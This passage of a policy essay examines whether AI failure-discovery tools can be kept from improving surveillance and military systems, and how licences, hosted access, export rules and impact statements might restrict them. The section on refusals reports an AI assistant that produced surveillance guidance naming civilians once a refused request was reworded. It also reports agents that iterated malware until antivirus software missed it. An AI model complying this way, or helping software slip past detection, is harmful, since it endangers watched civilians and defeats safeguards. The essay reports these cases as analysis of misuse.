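When police search for an unknown suspect, a false match can help the culprit and harm an innocent person. Software matched footage of a burglar in Milton Keynes with a police photograph of Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer who lived 100 miles away in Southampton and had never been to the city. Police arrested him at home on January 8, 2026 (Doughty Street Chambers, *Automated facial recognition software*) and held him for nearly ten hours, although he offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary.

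Choudhury said that the man in the footage looked about ten years younger than him and had no beard (Wilding and Booth, *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*). Thames Valley Police admitted to him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The force denies that the arrest was unlawful and says that officers made their own visual comparison. Either a more accurate model or a more careful comparison of the two pictures might have prevented the arrest.

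Choudhury's photograph was in the database only because police had already wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. Police now have a second photograph of him, and he fears that the system will pick him out again. He also has to disclose his arrests when he applies for security clearance.

People can't choose which errors a face recognition system makes about them. A student might want the software to miss her at a march on Saturday but to tell her apart on Monday from a shoplifter police are looking for, and the same software is running on both days. A missed match also helps only people someone is looking for, while a false match can affect anyone whose photograph is on file. Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, spent about six months in jail after a face recognition mistake and is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to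 TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

Hassein's essay suggests demanding that police be forbidden to use the software. Guariglia (2025), writing on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also calls for a ban in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, arguing that police use is too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not". A ban would prevent wrongful arrests like Choudhury's and also protect protesters.

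Where there is no ban, the case for repairing software used in ordinary police searches seems stronger to me than Hassein allows, because leaving it alone means more false matches, and these mostly affect the people Hassein wants to protect. But if a government jails people for attending a peaceful march, being identified may be much worse than a mistaken stop, and Hassein's argument is hard to answer.

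### A mask looks the same on a protester and a robber

Security researchers usually call anyone who tricks a model an attacker and try to harden models against such tricks. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out that a face recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. In 2019 the Pentagon agency DARPA announced a challenge to make machine learning "safe and incapable of being deceived". Albert and colleagues object that the agency never said who would be safe or from whom.

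Outsiders can also use a model's weaknesses to investigate it, and they lose that ability when engineers fix the weaknesses to keep criminals out. One technique can reveal whether a particular photograph was in a model's training data, which might help someone sue a face recognition company. Another can partly reconstruct a lender's secret model and show whether it takes race into account.

Albert and colleagues imagine an arms race between protesters and the state. Protesters wear masks, so the state adopts software that can recognize covered faces. The protesters switch to clothing designed to confuse the software, and the state hardens it against that too. They try specially made glasses, and the state stops relying on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk, which leaves the surveillance more invasive than it was at the start.

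This scenario is hypothetical, and Albert and colleagues don't document a state that went through all the steps. The first step is realistic, though, because developers greatly improved recognition of masked faces within months during the pandemic, mainly for customers with no interest in protests.

Hardening also has ordinary benefits, such as stopping a thief from tricking a phone into unlocking. Albert and colleagues therefore accept hardening in general, but they want vendors to refuse it where it threatens people's rights, for instance when an authoritarian government wants to identify protesters. They concede that voluntary promises have done little to stop abuses of commercial spyware.

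### Altering photographs before posting them

Some researchers have tried to make face recognition fail in order to protect people whose photographs companies copy from the internet. The best-known tool, introduced in *Fawkes* (2020), makes small changes to photographs of a person before that person posts them. The changes are hard for people to see but alter the representation a face recognition model computes. If a company builds its database from the altered photographs, an unaltered picture of the same person, such as one from a security camera, should not match them.

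GARD, the DARPA programme behind the 2019 challenge, partly funded Fawkes. Researchers who want to make models hard to deceive also need to study how models are deceived.

People had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times by April 2021. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested two versions of Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on photographs of 530 celebrities. They altered all the "posted" photographs of one celebrity, tried to recognise that person in unaltered ones, and repeated this for 20 people. The tools worked well against an older model, which failed to recognise protected people 55–77% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else.

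The researchers then used the same public tools to alter pictures of other people, and retrained the model on both ordinary and altered pictures. The retrained model recognised protected people about as well as anyone else. Developers usually fix a failure regime in the same way, by retraining on examples of it, but here the examples came from the protection tools.

A company could also wait for better models. The original Fawkes, released in July 2020, substantially fooled only the model it was designed against. The April 2021 update fooled its target model every time, and several older models too, but it failed against MagFace, a model published the month before. LowKey fooled MagFace but not a model that the researchers built from CLIP, the image-and-text model that several failure-discovery tools use.

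### Why stored photographs favour the watcher

A person has to alter a photograph before posting it, but a company that copies the photograph can choose its software years later, so the alteration has to fool every future model. Faces also change slowly enough that, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note, a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognise them at 30.

Updating the tool doesn't protect old pictures. The updated version of Fawkes normally fooled the model every time, but when half of a person's photographs had the original alterations and half had the updated ones, the model was wrong only 6% of the time. A single unaltered photograph could also undo much of the protection, and most people already have some online. The tools may even do harm if people trust them enough to post pictures they would otherwise have kept private. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded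 that people need legislation instead.

The experiments used tidy celebrity photographs, and only one person at a time used protection, which made the company's task easier. But in the experiments that person had altered every picture they posted, which made the task harder. The argument about timing doesn't depend on these choices.

It also applies to failures that nobody created on purpose. If a street camera records a protester in profile and the software misses her, the operator can keep the footage and search it again after fixing the software. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that a person who disguises their face in front of a camera has the advantage of moving second, because the system's makers have already chosen their defence. That advantage lasts only while the search is live. If the operator stores the footage, a failure protects the person only until the next version of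 the software, unless someone deletes the recording first.

Later tests of commercial products fit this pattern. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) tested Fawkes and other earlier tools against services from Amazon and Face++ and found that the tools became significantly less protective as the companies updated their software. The researchers were promoting a rival method, but their result is unsurprising. New tools continue to appear. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) describes one that needs only a single picture of the user and reports that it worked against ten recognition models.

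Such results may be too optimistic. Real systems usually find a face, straighten it and crop the picture before comparing it. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, found that most published tests skip some or all of these steps. When the researchers added the steps, a simple method's success rate fell from 54.8% to 24.4%, and a stronger method's fell from 92.9% to 86.0%. Both rates dropped more against newer models.

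Parlayıcı and colleagues then redesigned the alterations to account for those steps, and success rose to 74.6% and 98.2%. By finding when a protection tool failed and fixing the cause, they showed that debugging can help people hide as well as help others find them. But the new alterations can't protect photographs that a company has already copied, while a company that fixes its own system can use it on every photograph it holds.

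### Recognising military targets

In war, mistaking a civilian for a fighter can get the civilian killed, and missing a fighter can lead to other deaths. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) discuss three Israeli systems used in Gaza. According to press reports, Gospel suggests buildings to attack, Lavender marks people as suspected militants, and Where's Daddy signals when a marked person has come home. Khlaaf and colleagues call the systems error-prone and say they contributed to a significant civilian death toll. The Israeli military says its analysts must check each target independently.

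A failure-discovery tool might make a system like Lavender less dangerous to civilians. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system often marks people who have bought a second-hand phone from a fighter. If its developers discovered and fixed this, those people would come off the list. Khlaaf and colleagues don't make this argument and are more concerned with keeping personal data out of military AI.

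However, accuracy doesn't make an attack lawful. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians, and also attacks on fighters that would cause excessive civilian harm. If an army bombs a man because a system correctly detected that he was at home, it may kill his family too. More reliable detection would make more of these attacks possible. And if commanders put journalists on the target list, better recognition would help the army kill them.

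An army may also carry out more attacks once it trusts the system. Suppose it makes 100 strikes and 10% of them kill the wrong person, for a total of ten mistaken deaths. If a repair cuts the error rate to 5% and the army then makes 200 strikes, ten people still die by mistake. If each strike also kills three bystanders, bystander deaths rise from 300 to 600.

The same repair could protect people or harm them. Khlaaf and colleagues cite a proposal to use pictures from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to help Pentagon computers recognise battlefield conditions and find targets. Such pictures could teach a model to tell an ambulance from an army truck, which would save lives. They could also teach it to spot a truck under trees, which might save lives or end them, depending on who is in the truck.

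### When a repair mainly protects people

A useful test is whether people can hide from the system in the conditions where it fails. Closing the racial gaps in false matches mainly protects people nobody was looking for, while better recognition of masked faces mainly helped operators find people. Failures on side views and faces in deep shadow are probably more like failures on masked faces, although poor images can also cause false matches, as in Christopher Gatlin's case.

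If that is right, discovery tools may pose more of this risk than group-by-group tests, because they also find the lighting, angles and other conditions in which people can hide. This inference is based on failures that testers had named in advance, and nobody has compared the two approaches on a working surveillance system.

Who is on a watchlist usually matters more than which type of error a repair fixes. A repair that finds more of the people on the list protects the public when police have good evidence that all of them are dangerous. If the list consists of peaceful protesters, a repair benefits only the bystanders whom the software would have mistaken for them.

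Even with a legitimate list, the operator has to use the improvement to reduce false matches rather than to search many more people. Someone outside the police may have to enforce that choice, since British police forces soon gave up their fairer threshold.

Fixing a system's errors prevents the most harm where a match leads straight to an arrest or an attack, but an operator that skips checks is also a poor candidate for a more powerful system. Written rules may not be enough to make operators check matches. ID Tech reports that, according to the lawsuit over Alain Vizcay Osorio's arrest in Kentucky, the police department's policy already treated matches only as leads.

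Some safeguards protect people from false matches without making anyone easier to find. If police had needed solid independent evidence to arrest Choudhury, his work meetings might have cleared him first. And if they had deleted his photograph after wrongly arresting him in 2021, the software could not have matched it to the burglar.

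## Whether a general debugging method can be restricted

Some people are safer when a surveillance system fails, and they would benefit if its operator couldn't use a failure-discovery tool on it. d'Eon and colleagues called such misuse of their method, the Spotlight, "unavoidable", but an operator also needs a model, data and often a supplier, and some of those are easier to control than the method.

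### A search that uses only numbers

The Spotlight works only from the representations, the losses and the minimum total weight S, so the whole search has the form

weights = T(representations, losses, S)

Two users who supply the same numbers get the same weights, and a rule based on those numbers cannot be used to refuse one user and allow the other. Users with different purposes could easily supply the same numbers. For example, a civil rights auditor might want to know whether a face recognition model does badly on Black faces in poor light, while an engineer prepares the same model to search for people on a protest watchlist. If both use the same test photographs, their files will be identical.

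Even if a developer made the tool recognise numbers that came from a face recognition model, a user could disguise them without changing the result, because the search depends on the distances between examples. In the toy example with six points on a line, adding 100 to every position moves the spotlight from 9 to 109 but leaves every weight and the score unchanged.

With longer lists, the user can also rotate all the points together. A quarter turn takes the point (3, 4) to (−4, 3), which changes both numbers but leaves the point 5 units from the origin. In general, for a rotation Q and a shift b,

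|(Qx + b) − (Qμ + b)|² = |x − μ|²

The left side is the squared distance from a disguised example to the disguised centre, and the right side is the squared distance between them before the disguise. Since the weights depend only on these distances and the precision, the best spotlight picks out the same examples as before, and the disguise takes a line or two of code.

d'Eon and colleagues also ran the search on a model that predicts how people will rate films. One spotlight picked out three- and four-star action and adventure films rated by people who had reviewed many others. Another picked out highly rated dramas reviewed by a few people with little reviewing history. Apart from a larger spotlight size, the search needed no change to go from faces to films.

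The argument is weaker for tools such as Domino, PRIME and *GH-ESD*, which process the images themselves, because a program could at least check what the images contain.

### Refusing to work on faces

A tool that receives pictures could refuse to run if it found faces in them, but this would block a lot of good work. It would have prevented the FairFace experiment, and it would stop phone companies from using the tool to find out why their software locks out some owners. A narrower rule might allow models that unlock phones and refuse those that search crowds, but the test photographs could be the same for both. Checking for faces would also miss harmful systems that don't use them, such as a censor's text filter.

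If the code is open, an operator can delete the check. Operators don't need advanced hardware either. Each Spotlight search took under a minute on one graphics processor, of a type that Nvidia introduced in 2017. In the largest image test, the representations of 50,000 photographs took up about 100 megabytes. Export controls on the newest AI chips may slow a company that is training a large model, but they won't affect a search this small.

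### Tools that need something from someone else

Some debugging tools need a separate model as well as a file of numbers, so the model's supplier may be able to refuse access. Domino needs CLIP, but OpenAI published CLIP's weights (the internal numbers that let anyone run a copy) in 2021. A tool that sends pictures or questions to a model on a company's servers is easier to control, because the company can refuse the requests. The user might then switch to a model that runs on their own computers, perhaps with worse results.

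Restricting data would mostly affect people who have none of their own. FairFace's licence lets anyone reuse the photographs if they give credit, whereas the two collections that d'Eon and colleagues used for object images and film ratings exclude commercial use. Stricter terms for FairFace might have stopped a law-abiding company from using it. But an operator wants to test its system on the pictures the system will receive, and its own cameras supply those.

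NIST has tighter control over its test data because it keeps the photographs and runs each company's software on them. It could refuse to test a surveillance supplier's software, or give the supplier only an average score. Instead, it accepts developers from around the world and publishes detailed results, which also help buyers and critics see where a product fails.

*CB-SLICE* works only on concept bottleneck models, so the owner of an ordinary face recognition product can't run it on that product. But the owner could build a concept bottleneck model without anyone's permission. The tool's code is public, and other researchers have developed methods that let software propose the named features such a model needs.

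The company that makes a face recognition model usually has more control over whether buyers can debug it than the makers of the debugging tool do. A police force that buys a closed product may receive only names and similarity scores. It can't use the Spotlight without the model's representations, and it can't retrain the model on the failures it finds without the weights. It could still use a tool that needs only the product's outputs, and then move its cameras or change its threshold. To change the model itself, it would have to go back to the supplier.

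### Keeping the code private

Withholding the Spotlight's code would do little to restrict the method, because the paper gives the formula for the weights, the penalty and the settings. A competent programmer could probably write a working version in a day, and an AI coding assistant could do it faster. To prevent this, researchers would have to keep the method itself secret, and then other scientists couldn't check or improve it.

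An operator without the Spotlight could also start with ordinary clustering software, which most data scientists already have. d'Eon and colleagues compared the Spotlight with a clustering routine that groups examples by their representations and ignores the losses. In three of four tests, the first spotlight had a higher average loss than any cluster. In the fourth, on Amazon reviews, two clusters had higher losses but contained fewer reviews. An operator who relied on clustering might therefore find a failure split across several clusters, or miss it.

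Withholding code mostly stops people who lack the skill or time to write their own. A small hospital or a civil rights group is more likely to be in that position than a surveillance company with a team of engineers.

Computer security researchers have long objected to this kind of secrecy. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes their broad consensus that hiding how a system works is an inadequate defence, and that openness often leads to faster repairs. The first point applies well to the Spotlight, since a determined user can reconstruct it. The second applies less well. Fixing a published flaw in a web browser makes its users safer, but fixing a flaw in a system that tracks dissidents can leave the dissidents worse off.

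Publication also makes it hard to predict who will use a tool. *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*, by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, concludes that openly releasing large general-purpose AI models will probably increase both the benefits and the risks, and that technical tests can't anticipate every use. The agency could not say which effect would be larger. A debugging method is far less powerful than such a model, so both effects are presumably smaller, but the uncertainty is similar.

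### Licences that forbid harmful uses

A responsible-use licence lets people copy and modify software as long as they don't use it for listed purposes. The terms normally pass to anyone who receives a copy, and the copyright holder can sue a user who breaks them. The 2022 licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion prohibits some uses in law enforcement. The makers of a failure-discovery tool could similarly forbid its use on systems that identify protesters.

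Companies with lawyers and universities with ethics committees would probably obey the licence, but a secret police force would have little reason to. The researchers would probably never find out, and they would struggle to sue a foreign government if they did. Anyone can also avoid the licence without infringing copyright by writing a new version from the published formulas, because copyright protects the text of a program and not the mathematical method.

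Vague licence terms might deter people who want to expose harm. If a licence forbade any use "on surveillance systems", an auditor who used the method to reveal a police system's errors on Black faces would breach it. A clause that allowed audits but forbade repairs would make little sense either, since a police force could read the published audit and make the repair. Restrictions on use also conflict with the usual definition of open-source software, so some projects and companies won't include code that carries them.

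A licence can still be useful inside a company, because an engineer who objects to a contract with a security ministry can cite the licence as a legal reason in addition to a moral one.

### Hosted tools and identity checks

The makers of a tool could keep it on their own servers and let approved customers send data to it. They would then have a record of who uses it and could cut off a customer's access. *Navigating Dual-Use*, by the AI security company Irregular, recommends a range of responses to requests for help with hacking. A provider can allow a request, allow it and monitor the user, ask for proof of identity first, refuse it and keep monitoring, or simply refuse.

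Irregular recommends stricter checks for expert techniques than for those taught to undergraduates, because basic knowledge is easy to get elsewhere. By that standard, much of failure discovery should be freely available, since measuring distances and taking a weighted average of errors are ordinary statistics. A user can also split a suspicious task into innocent-looking steps. In Irregular's example, someone could request a port scanner, a program that looks for ways into a computer, as one script that lists numbers and another that opens a connection.

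Any filter will miss some harmful users and stop some harmless ones, and if harmful users are rare, most of the people it stops will be harmless. Suppose 100,000 customers want help with image recognition and 100 of them are working on harmful systems. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful projects and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would stop 90 harmful projects and 1,998 harmless ones. The provider could ask flagged customers for more information instead of refusing them, but it would need people to review the answers.

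Identity checks work best against criminals who need to stay anonymous. A national police force can prove who it is, so the provider still has to decide whether it wants that customer. An activist auditing the same police force may be afraid to register. Hospitals may also be unwilling to send patient data to an outside server, even if they send only representations and losses.

Attackers can also use an approved customer's identity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the company that makes the Claude models, describes criminals who stole the digital keys that businesses used to access AI services. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and their requests would have carried a real customer's credentials.

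### The monitoring tool that ChatGPT helped to debug

There is no public record of a surveillance operator using a hosted failure-discovery tool. The nearest evidence is that providers of general AI assistants have caught people using them to build surveillance software.

OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (February 2025) described a group of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. The users wrote in Chinese, worked during Chinese business hours and seemed to type their requests by hand. They asked ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a tool called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to the pitches, the tool collected posts from sites such as X, Facebook and Telegram and searched them for calls to join demonstrations about human rights in China. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that the tool's findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to agents monitoring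 protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not verify those claims.

One account in the group used ChatGPT to edit and debug code that appeared to run the monitoring tool. This was ordinary code debugging, not a search for the inputs on which a model fails. Still, it shows how a provider can detect someone repairing a harmful system. The sales pitches probably made detection much easier. If the programmer had only pasted in an error message and asked for a fix, the request might have looked like millions of others. OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, lists modifying code among the requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context.

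The ban cut the users off from those accounts, but they could keep the code that ChatGPT had already helped to fix. The monitoring tool also didn't appear to need ChatGPT. Its code mostly referred to a small version of Llama, an open-weight model from Meta that people can run on their own computers. OpenAI couldn't see whether anyone had deployed the tool, or where. Meta's terms for that version of Llama already prohibited espionage, but they apparently didn't deter the programmer.

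Later that year, OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) described similar cases. One user wanted project plans for a social media "probe" that would scan for political, ethnic and religious content. Another wanted a proposal for software that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn when "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs were travelling. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI couldn't tell whether a government had used the tools. It called its findings a "limited snapshot" because it could report only the accounts it had caught.

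A provider may also see only part of a user's work, because users can divide it between several companies. OpenAI noted in its February 2026 update that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. A ban by one company may then delay them only until they move the task to another.

### Refusals, and a system that nobody could switch off

An assistant can also refuse a harmful request without anyone banning the user. Anthropic's September 2026 report gives some idea of how well this works. According to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), by the anoni.net community, the report covers surveillance operations that Anthropic disrupted between January and July 2026. State-linked organisations, government contractors and spyware companies had used Claude to build and run the operations.

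Claude refused some requests, including several for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas. According to the article's Chinese edition, it also refused to write a surveillance report, but when the user reworded the request, it complied and produced guidance that named ten civilians. Another operation ran its finished system entirely on local models. Anthropic banned the accounts but could not disable the system.

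Researchers at the Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that studies digital attacks on activists and journalists, credited Anthropic with stopping several operations before they reached a large scale. They suggested that providers look for suspicious combinations of tasks instead of obviously repressive words. A request to work out where someone lives could come from a delivery company, but it is more suspicious if the same user is also monitoring an exile community, guessing its members' political views and listing their personal weaknesses.

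This advice could help a company that hosts a failure-discovery tool. The company would learn very little from a request to find errors on side views, but it would learn more from a customer who uploads street-camera footage, asks about covered faces and wants fewer missed matches. That customer could be trying to find missing children, so the company would still need to ask about the purpose.

The clearest case of AI being used to test and repair a harmful system involves malware. Anthropic found that a Russian espionage group had set up AI agents to check whether security products detected its malicious software. If they did, the agents changed the software, rebuilt it and tried again until nothing detected it. Anthropic disrupted the group's use of Claude, but by then the group had planned or carried out operations against more than 20 organisations. Repairing malware this way is easier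 to automate than repairing a face recognition model, because antivirus software gives a clear result each time, while checking a face recognition model requires somebody to know who is in the picture.

### Removing knowledge from the model

Refusals and bans do little once people can download a model, because they can retrain it not to refuse and nobody monitors how they use it. Government testers found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

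Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before the open release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported the results of the company's test on real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
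| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released version kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3, probably because hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to preserve. On a test of AI coding agents, the released model scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5.

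A hacker who wants a better open model can download DeepSeek's or try to teach Kimi the material that was cut. The cuts therefore probably hinder mainly people who have only one model and little expertise. They also make Kimi less useful to a company that wants to test its own defences.

The approach would work even less well for failure discovery. A developer can at least identify documents about breaking into computers, but keeping a model from helping someone find failure regimes would mean removing clustering, weighted averages and the practice of checking where a prediction goes wrong. That would ruin the model for most scientific work, including medical safety tests.

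### The precedent of hacking tools

Governments have already tried to control a dual-use tool for finding weaknesses. Security testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission so that the owner can fix the flaws, use much the same software as criminals. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added controls related to "intrusion software". The term covers programs that get past a device's defences to extract data or change how it runs. Reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments had created pressure for these controls.

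Members agreed to require export licences for software that generates, operates, delivers or communicates with intrusion software, and for the technical knowledge needed to develop it. Their definition of intrusion software explicitly excludes debuggers, which programmers use to examine faulty code.

Security researchers objected that the rules still covered much of their work. A researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might need a licence before sending the company a demonstration, and a multinational firm might need one if its engineers in two countries were working on the same attack. When the United States proposed its version in May 2015, the Commerce Department received more than 200 comments, most of them critical, and went back to negotiate. Researchers demonstrate flaws at phone-hacking contests so that manufacturers can fix them, but that year Hewlett-Packard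 withdrew from one in Tokyo because it found the export rules too difficult to comply with.

In December 2017 the members exempted technical knowledge shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyberattack. They also narrowed the software controls to focus on tools that command intrusion software, and exempted some tools for authorised updates. Separating much of the defensive work from the sale of spyware had taken four years. Export licensing also protects people only if the government granting the licences is willing to refuse them. Israel, which is not a member, meanwhile allowed exports of the Pegasus phone spyware to governments that used it against journalists.

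The compromise relied partly on the computer owner's permission, which distinguishes a security tester from an intruder. That distinction doesn't help with harmful AI systems, because the owner of a surveillance system will readily give permission to debug it, and nobody asks the people it watches, who might object.

The Wassenaar lists also exempt software released without restrictions on further distribution. Even if governments added failure-discovery tools to the lists, the exemption would probably cover the Spotlight's public code. Without the exemption, researchers would risk breaking the law whenever they posted a general statistical method online.

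### Controlling the sale instead of the method

The European Union's revised export regulation of 2021 still has a list of controlled products, but it can also require a licence for cyber-surveillance products that aren't on the list. An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted product if a national authority tells it that the product may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. An exporter that learns of such an intended use through its own checks must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

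Under this rule, the same software might need a licence for one customer but not for another. That suits a dual-use product much better than a rule based on the mathematics. The past customers of European companies also matter. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that Morpho, the French company that later became part of Idemia, had won a 2015 contract to supply face recognition equipment to the Shanghai police.

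But the rule has large gaps. It covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunications systems. The European Commission's 2024 guidance says that face recognition used to analyse stored video may qualify, but a general debugging tool almost certainly doesn't. The rule also applies only to exports from the EU, so it doesn't cover sales to police forces inside it. And an exporter that asks few questions may never learn enough to have to report anything.

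Even so, an end-use rule can cover the sale of repaired software without mentioning the tool used to repair it. If a French company uses the Spotlight to find out why its software misses faces in profile, it doesn't have to notify an export authority. When the company tries to sell the improved software to a foreign security ministry, the authority may be able to stop the sale. A hospital that uses the same tool on its X-ray classifier doesn't have to apply for permission.

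### How far misuse is unavoidable

D'Eon and colleagues' claim is nearly right for an open algorithm. They could have chosen not to publish the Spotlight, but other methods for finding similar failures already existed. Once the formulas were public, no licence or built-in check could stop a capable operator from using them. Trying to restrict the method now would mainly burden the auditors and hospitals that use it openly.

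Providers can restrict hosted tools to some extent. They have detected people building surveillance systems, refused some requests and closed accounts, sometimes before an operation grew large. These cases involved general assistants, so they are only indirect evidence about tools for finding AI failures. They suggest that hosted controls work best while the operator still depends on the provider and has revealed the project's purpose. The controls work badly once the operator has working code and a local model.

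The generality of a debugging method hardly affects whether its end uses can be restricted. A law can forbid police to search for the faces of peaceful protesters, whichever tool the supplier used to improve the software. Suppliers can also refuse customers, and some large companies have stopped selling face recognition to the police. Surveillance is hardest to restrict when a government wants to track its critics and has its own AI industry, as China does. Such a government won't pass a law against its own surveillance, and it doesn't need a foreign company to find or fix failures in its software.

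## How developers weigh misuse against fairness and robustness

Researchers have little control over who uses a debugging method once they publish it, so they need to think about misuse beforehand. The impact statement is often the only public sign that they did, and it tends to be short in papers on finding AI failures.

### What researchers write about harm

Sagar and colleagues, who gave the example of the driverless car in a tropical city, wrote a three-sentence impact statement that lists benefits and ends, "We do not foresee any direct societal harm." Their tool learns which combinations of rotation, darkness and colour saturation make an image classifier fail. On AlexNet, an old classifier, it found 499 failures, while none of five simpler search strategies found more than 44. Street cameras also produce tilted pictures when they hang at an angle and dark ones at night, so the tool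 could help someone improve a surveillance system. The statement may be literally true, since the tool would hurt people only if someone applied it to a harmful system. But that is true of almost any research method, and by considering only direct harm, the statement leaves out dual-use risk.

The newer *CB-SLICE* paper has a longer impact statement but identifies no ethical concerns beyond "standard considerations". *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), which presents a rival tool, has no impact statement, although one of its experiments is relevant to censorship. A model trained to detect toxic comments recognised 61% of them overall, but only 25% of those in a group that the tool picked out. Most comments in that group expressed positive attitudes towards minorities. Knowing what a filter misses would help a website remove abuse, but it would also help a government delete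 political posts.

*Light Cones For Vision* (2026), which describes a way to find objects and their parts in pictures, mentions surveillance but concludes that the work adds no "unique dual-use risks beyond standard computer vision". The paper is right to consider what risk the method adds, but it gives no evidence for its conclusion.

*Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) tested whether models classify the same movement differently depending on a figure's skin texture. The researchers made 8,400 artificial videos in which figures with seven different skin textures performed identical movements. The paper warns of a different misuse, in which someone uses auditing tools to rank people by demographic group in surveillance or advertising. The warning doesn't cover a surveillance company that uses an audit to improve its own product.

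*FunFace* (2026) acknowledges the risk more openly. It presents a training method that helps face recognition cope with poor images, and its ethical statement says that this "may also enhance surveillance capabilities". The results support this, since almost all of the improvement is on the kind of image that a surveillance operator has. On a benchmark of faces from surveillance cameras, with a threshold that accepted 1% of false matches, the new method recognised 16.2% of true matches, compared with 10.4% for an earlier method trained on the same data. On an easy set of portraits, the new method scored 99.85% and the earlier one 99.80%.

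*FunFace* lists among its safeguards a commitment to release its code and trained models for transparency. Releasing them lets outsiders check the results, but it also lets surveillance operators download the better model, so it is odd to count this as a protection against misuse.

In the 2021 paper introducing OpenAI's image-and-text model CLIP, Radford and colleagues tested how well the model could do surveillance, using 515 images from security cameras. CLIP chose the right general description of the scene 92% of the time, but only 51% when the options included a description that was nearly right. It did little better than chance at spotting small details. It named celebrities correctly 59% of the time with 100 names to choose from and 43% with 1,000. They concluded that existing products were better at such tasks, but that CLIP might make unusual kinds of surveillance easier where no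 specialised model existed.

Those numbers gave readers something specific to dispute, unlike a statement that no harm is foreseen. They also turned out to be a lower bound on what CLIP could be used to do, because testing a model as released can't show what others will build from it. Later that year, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used CLIP to build the face recognition model that defeated LowKey's altered photographs.

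### The exemption for generic methods

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required authors to write a separate impact statement in 2020. NeurIPS (2021) replaced this with a checklist that includes harms such as disinformation and surveillance for authors to consider, but authors can choose where to discuss them. The conference raised the page limit at the same time but began counting this discussion towards it, so authors who discuss misuse have less room for experiments.

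Under the 2026 NeurIPS checklist, authors should point out any "direct path" from their work to a harmful application. Authors who improve image generators might mention deepfakes (realistic fake pictures or videos). But those who develop "a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks" do not need to mention that it could speed up the training of deepfake models.

This advice is sensible for a training algorithm. Such an algorithm helps every kind of model, so its inventor has nothing specific to say about deepfakes. If every paper listed every bad use, readers would ignore the lists. By the same reasoning, d'Eon and colleagues could have left surveillance out of the Spotlight paper, since their tool works on film ratings as well as faces.

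But a debugging tool gives its user more specific help than a training algorithm does. It picks out the people or conditions that a particular system handles badly, and researchers often demonstrate it on faces. Under another line in the same checklist, which suits these tools better, authors should consider harms that arise when a technology is "being used as intended and functioning correctly". Surveillance does much of its damage this way. A paper that tests a tool only on birds and handwritten digits could reasonably claim the exemption. The Spotlight picked out faces in shadow and in profile, and that link to surveillance seems direct enough to mention.

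In its advice on limitations, the checklist encourages authors to publish the conditions under which their methods fail, and gives the example of a face recognition algorithm that does poorly in low light or at low resolution. Dropping this advice would be a mistake because buyers need to know about such failures, but a surveillance supplier can use the same disclosure to decide what to improve.

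A checklist also can't ensure that researchers think carefully about the effects of their work. In the checklist for *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) answered "yes" when asked whether they had discussed both positive and negative effects, but the impact statement they point to describes only benefits, in healthcare and finance.

The tool estimates whether a model's errors have increased after deployment, before the right answers are known. A second model learns to flag inputs that the first will get badly wrong, and the tool raises an alarm when too many are flagged. In tests on data such as house prices and bicycle rentals, it caught between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases, and usually fewer than a quarter of the cases it flagged were false alarms. The tool deserved further discussion because surveillance operators seldom learn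 who was really in a picture, so a version for faces could be very useful to them. They would still need some labeled examples to set it up, and nobody has shown that it works as well on faces.

*Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024), which helps detect when a classifier's answer is unreliable, marks the checklist's question about safeguards as not applicable, on the grounds that the method is for "general classification tasks" and requires no release of unsafe data or models. d'Eon and colleagues also cited generality, but to argue that misuse was unavoidable.

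### Is misuse unlikely?

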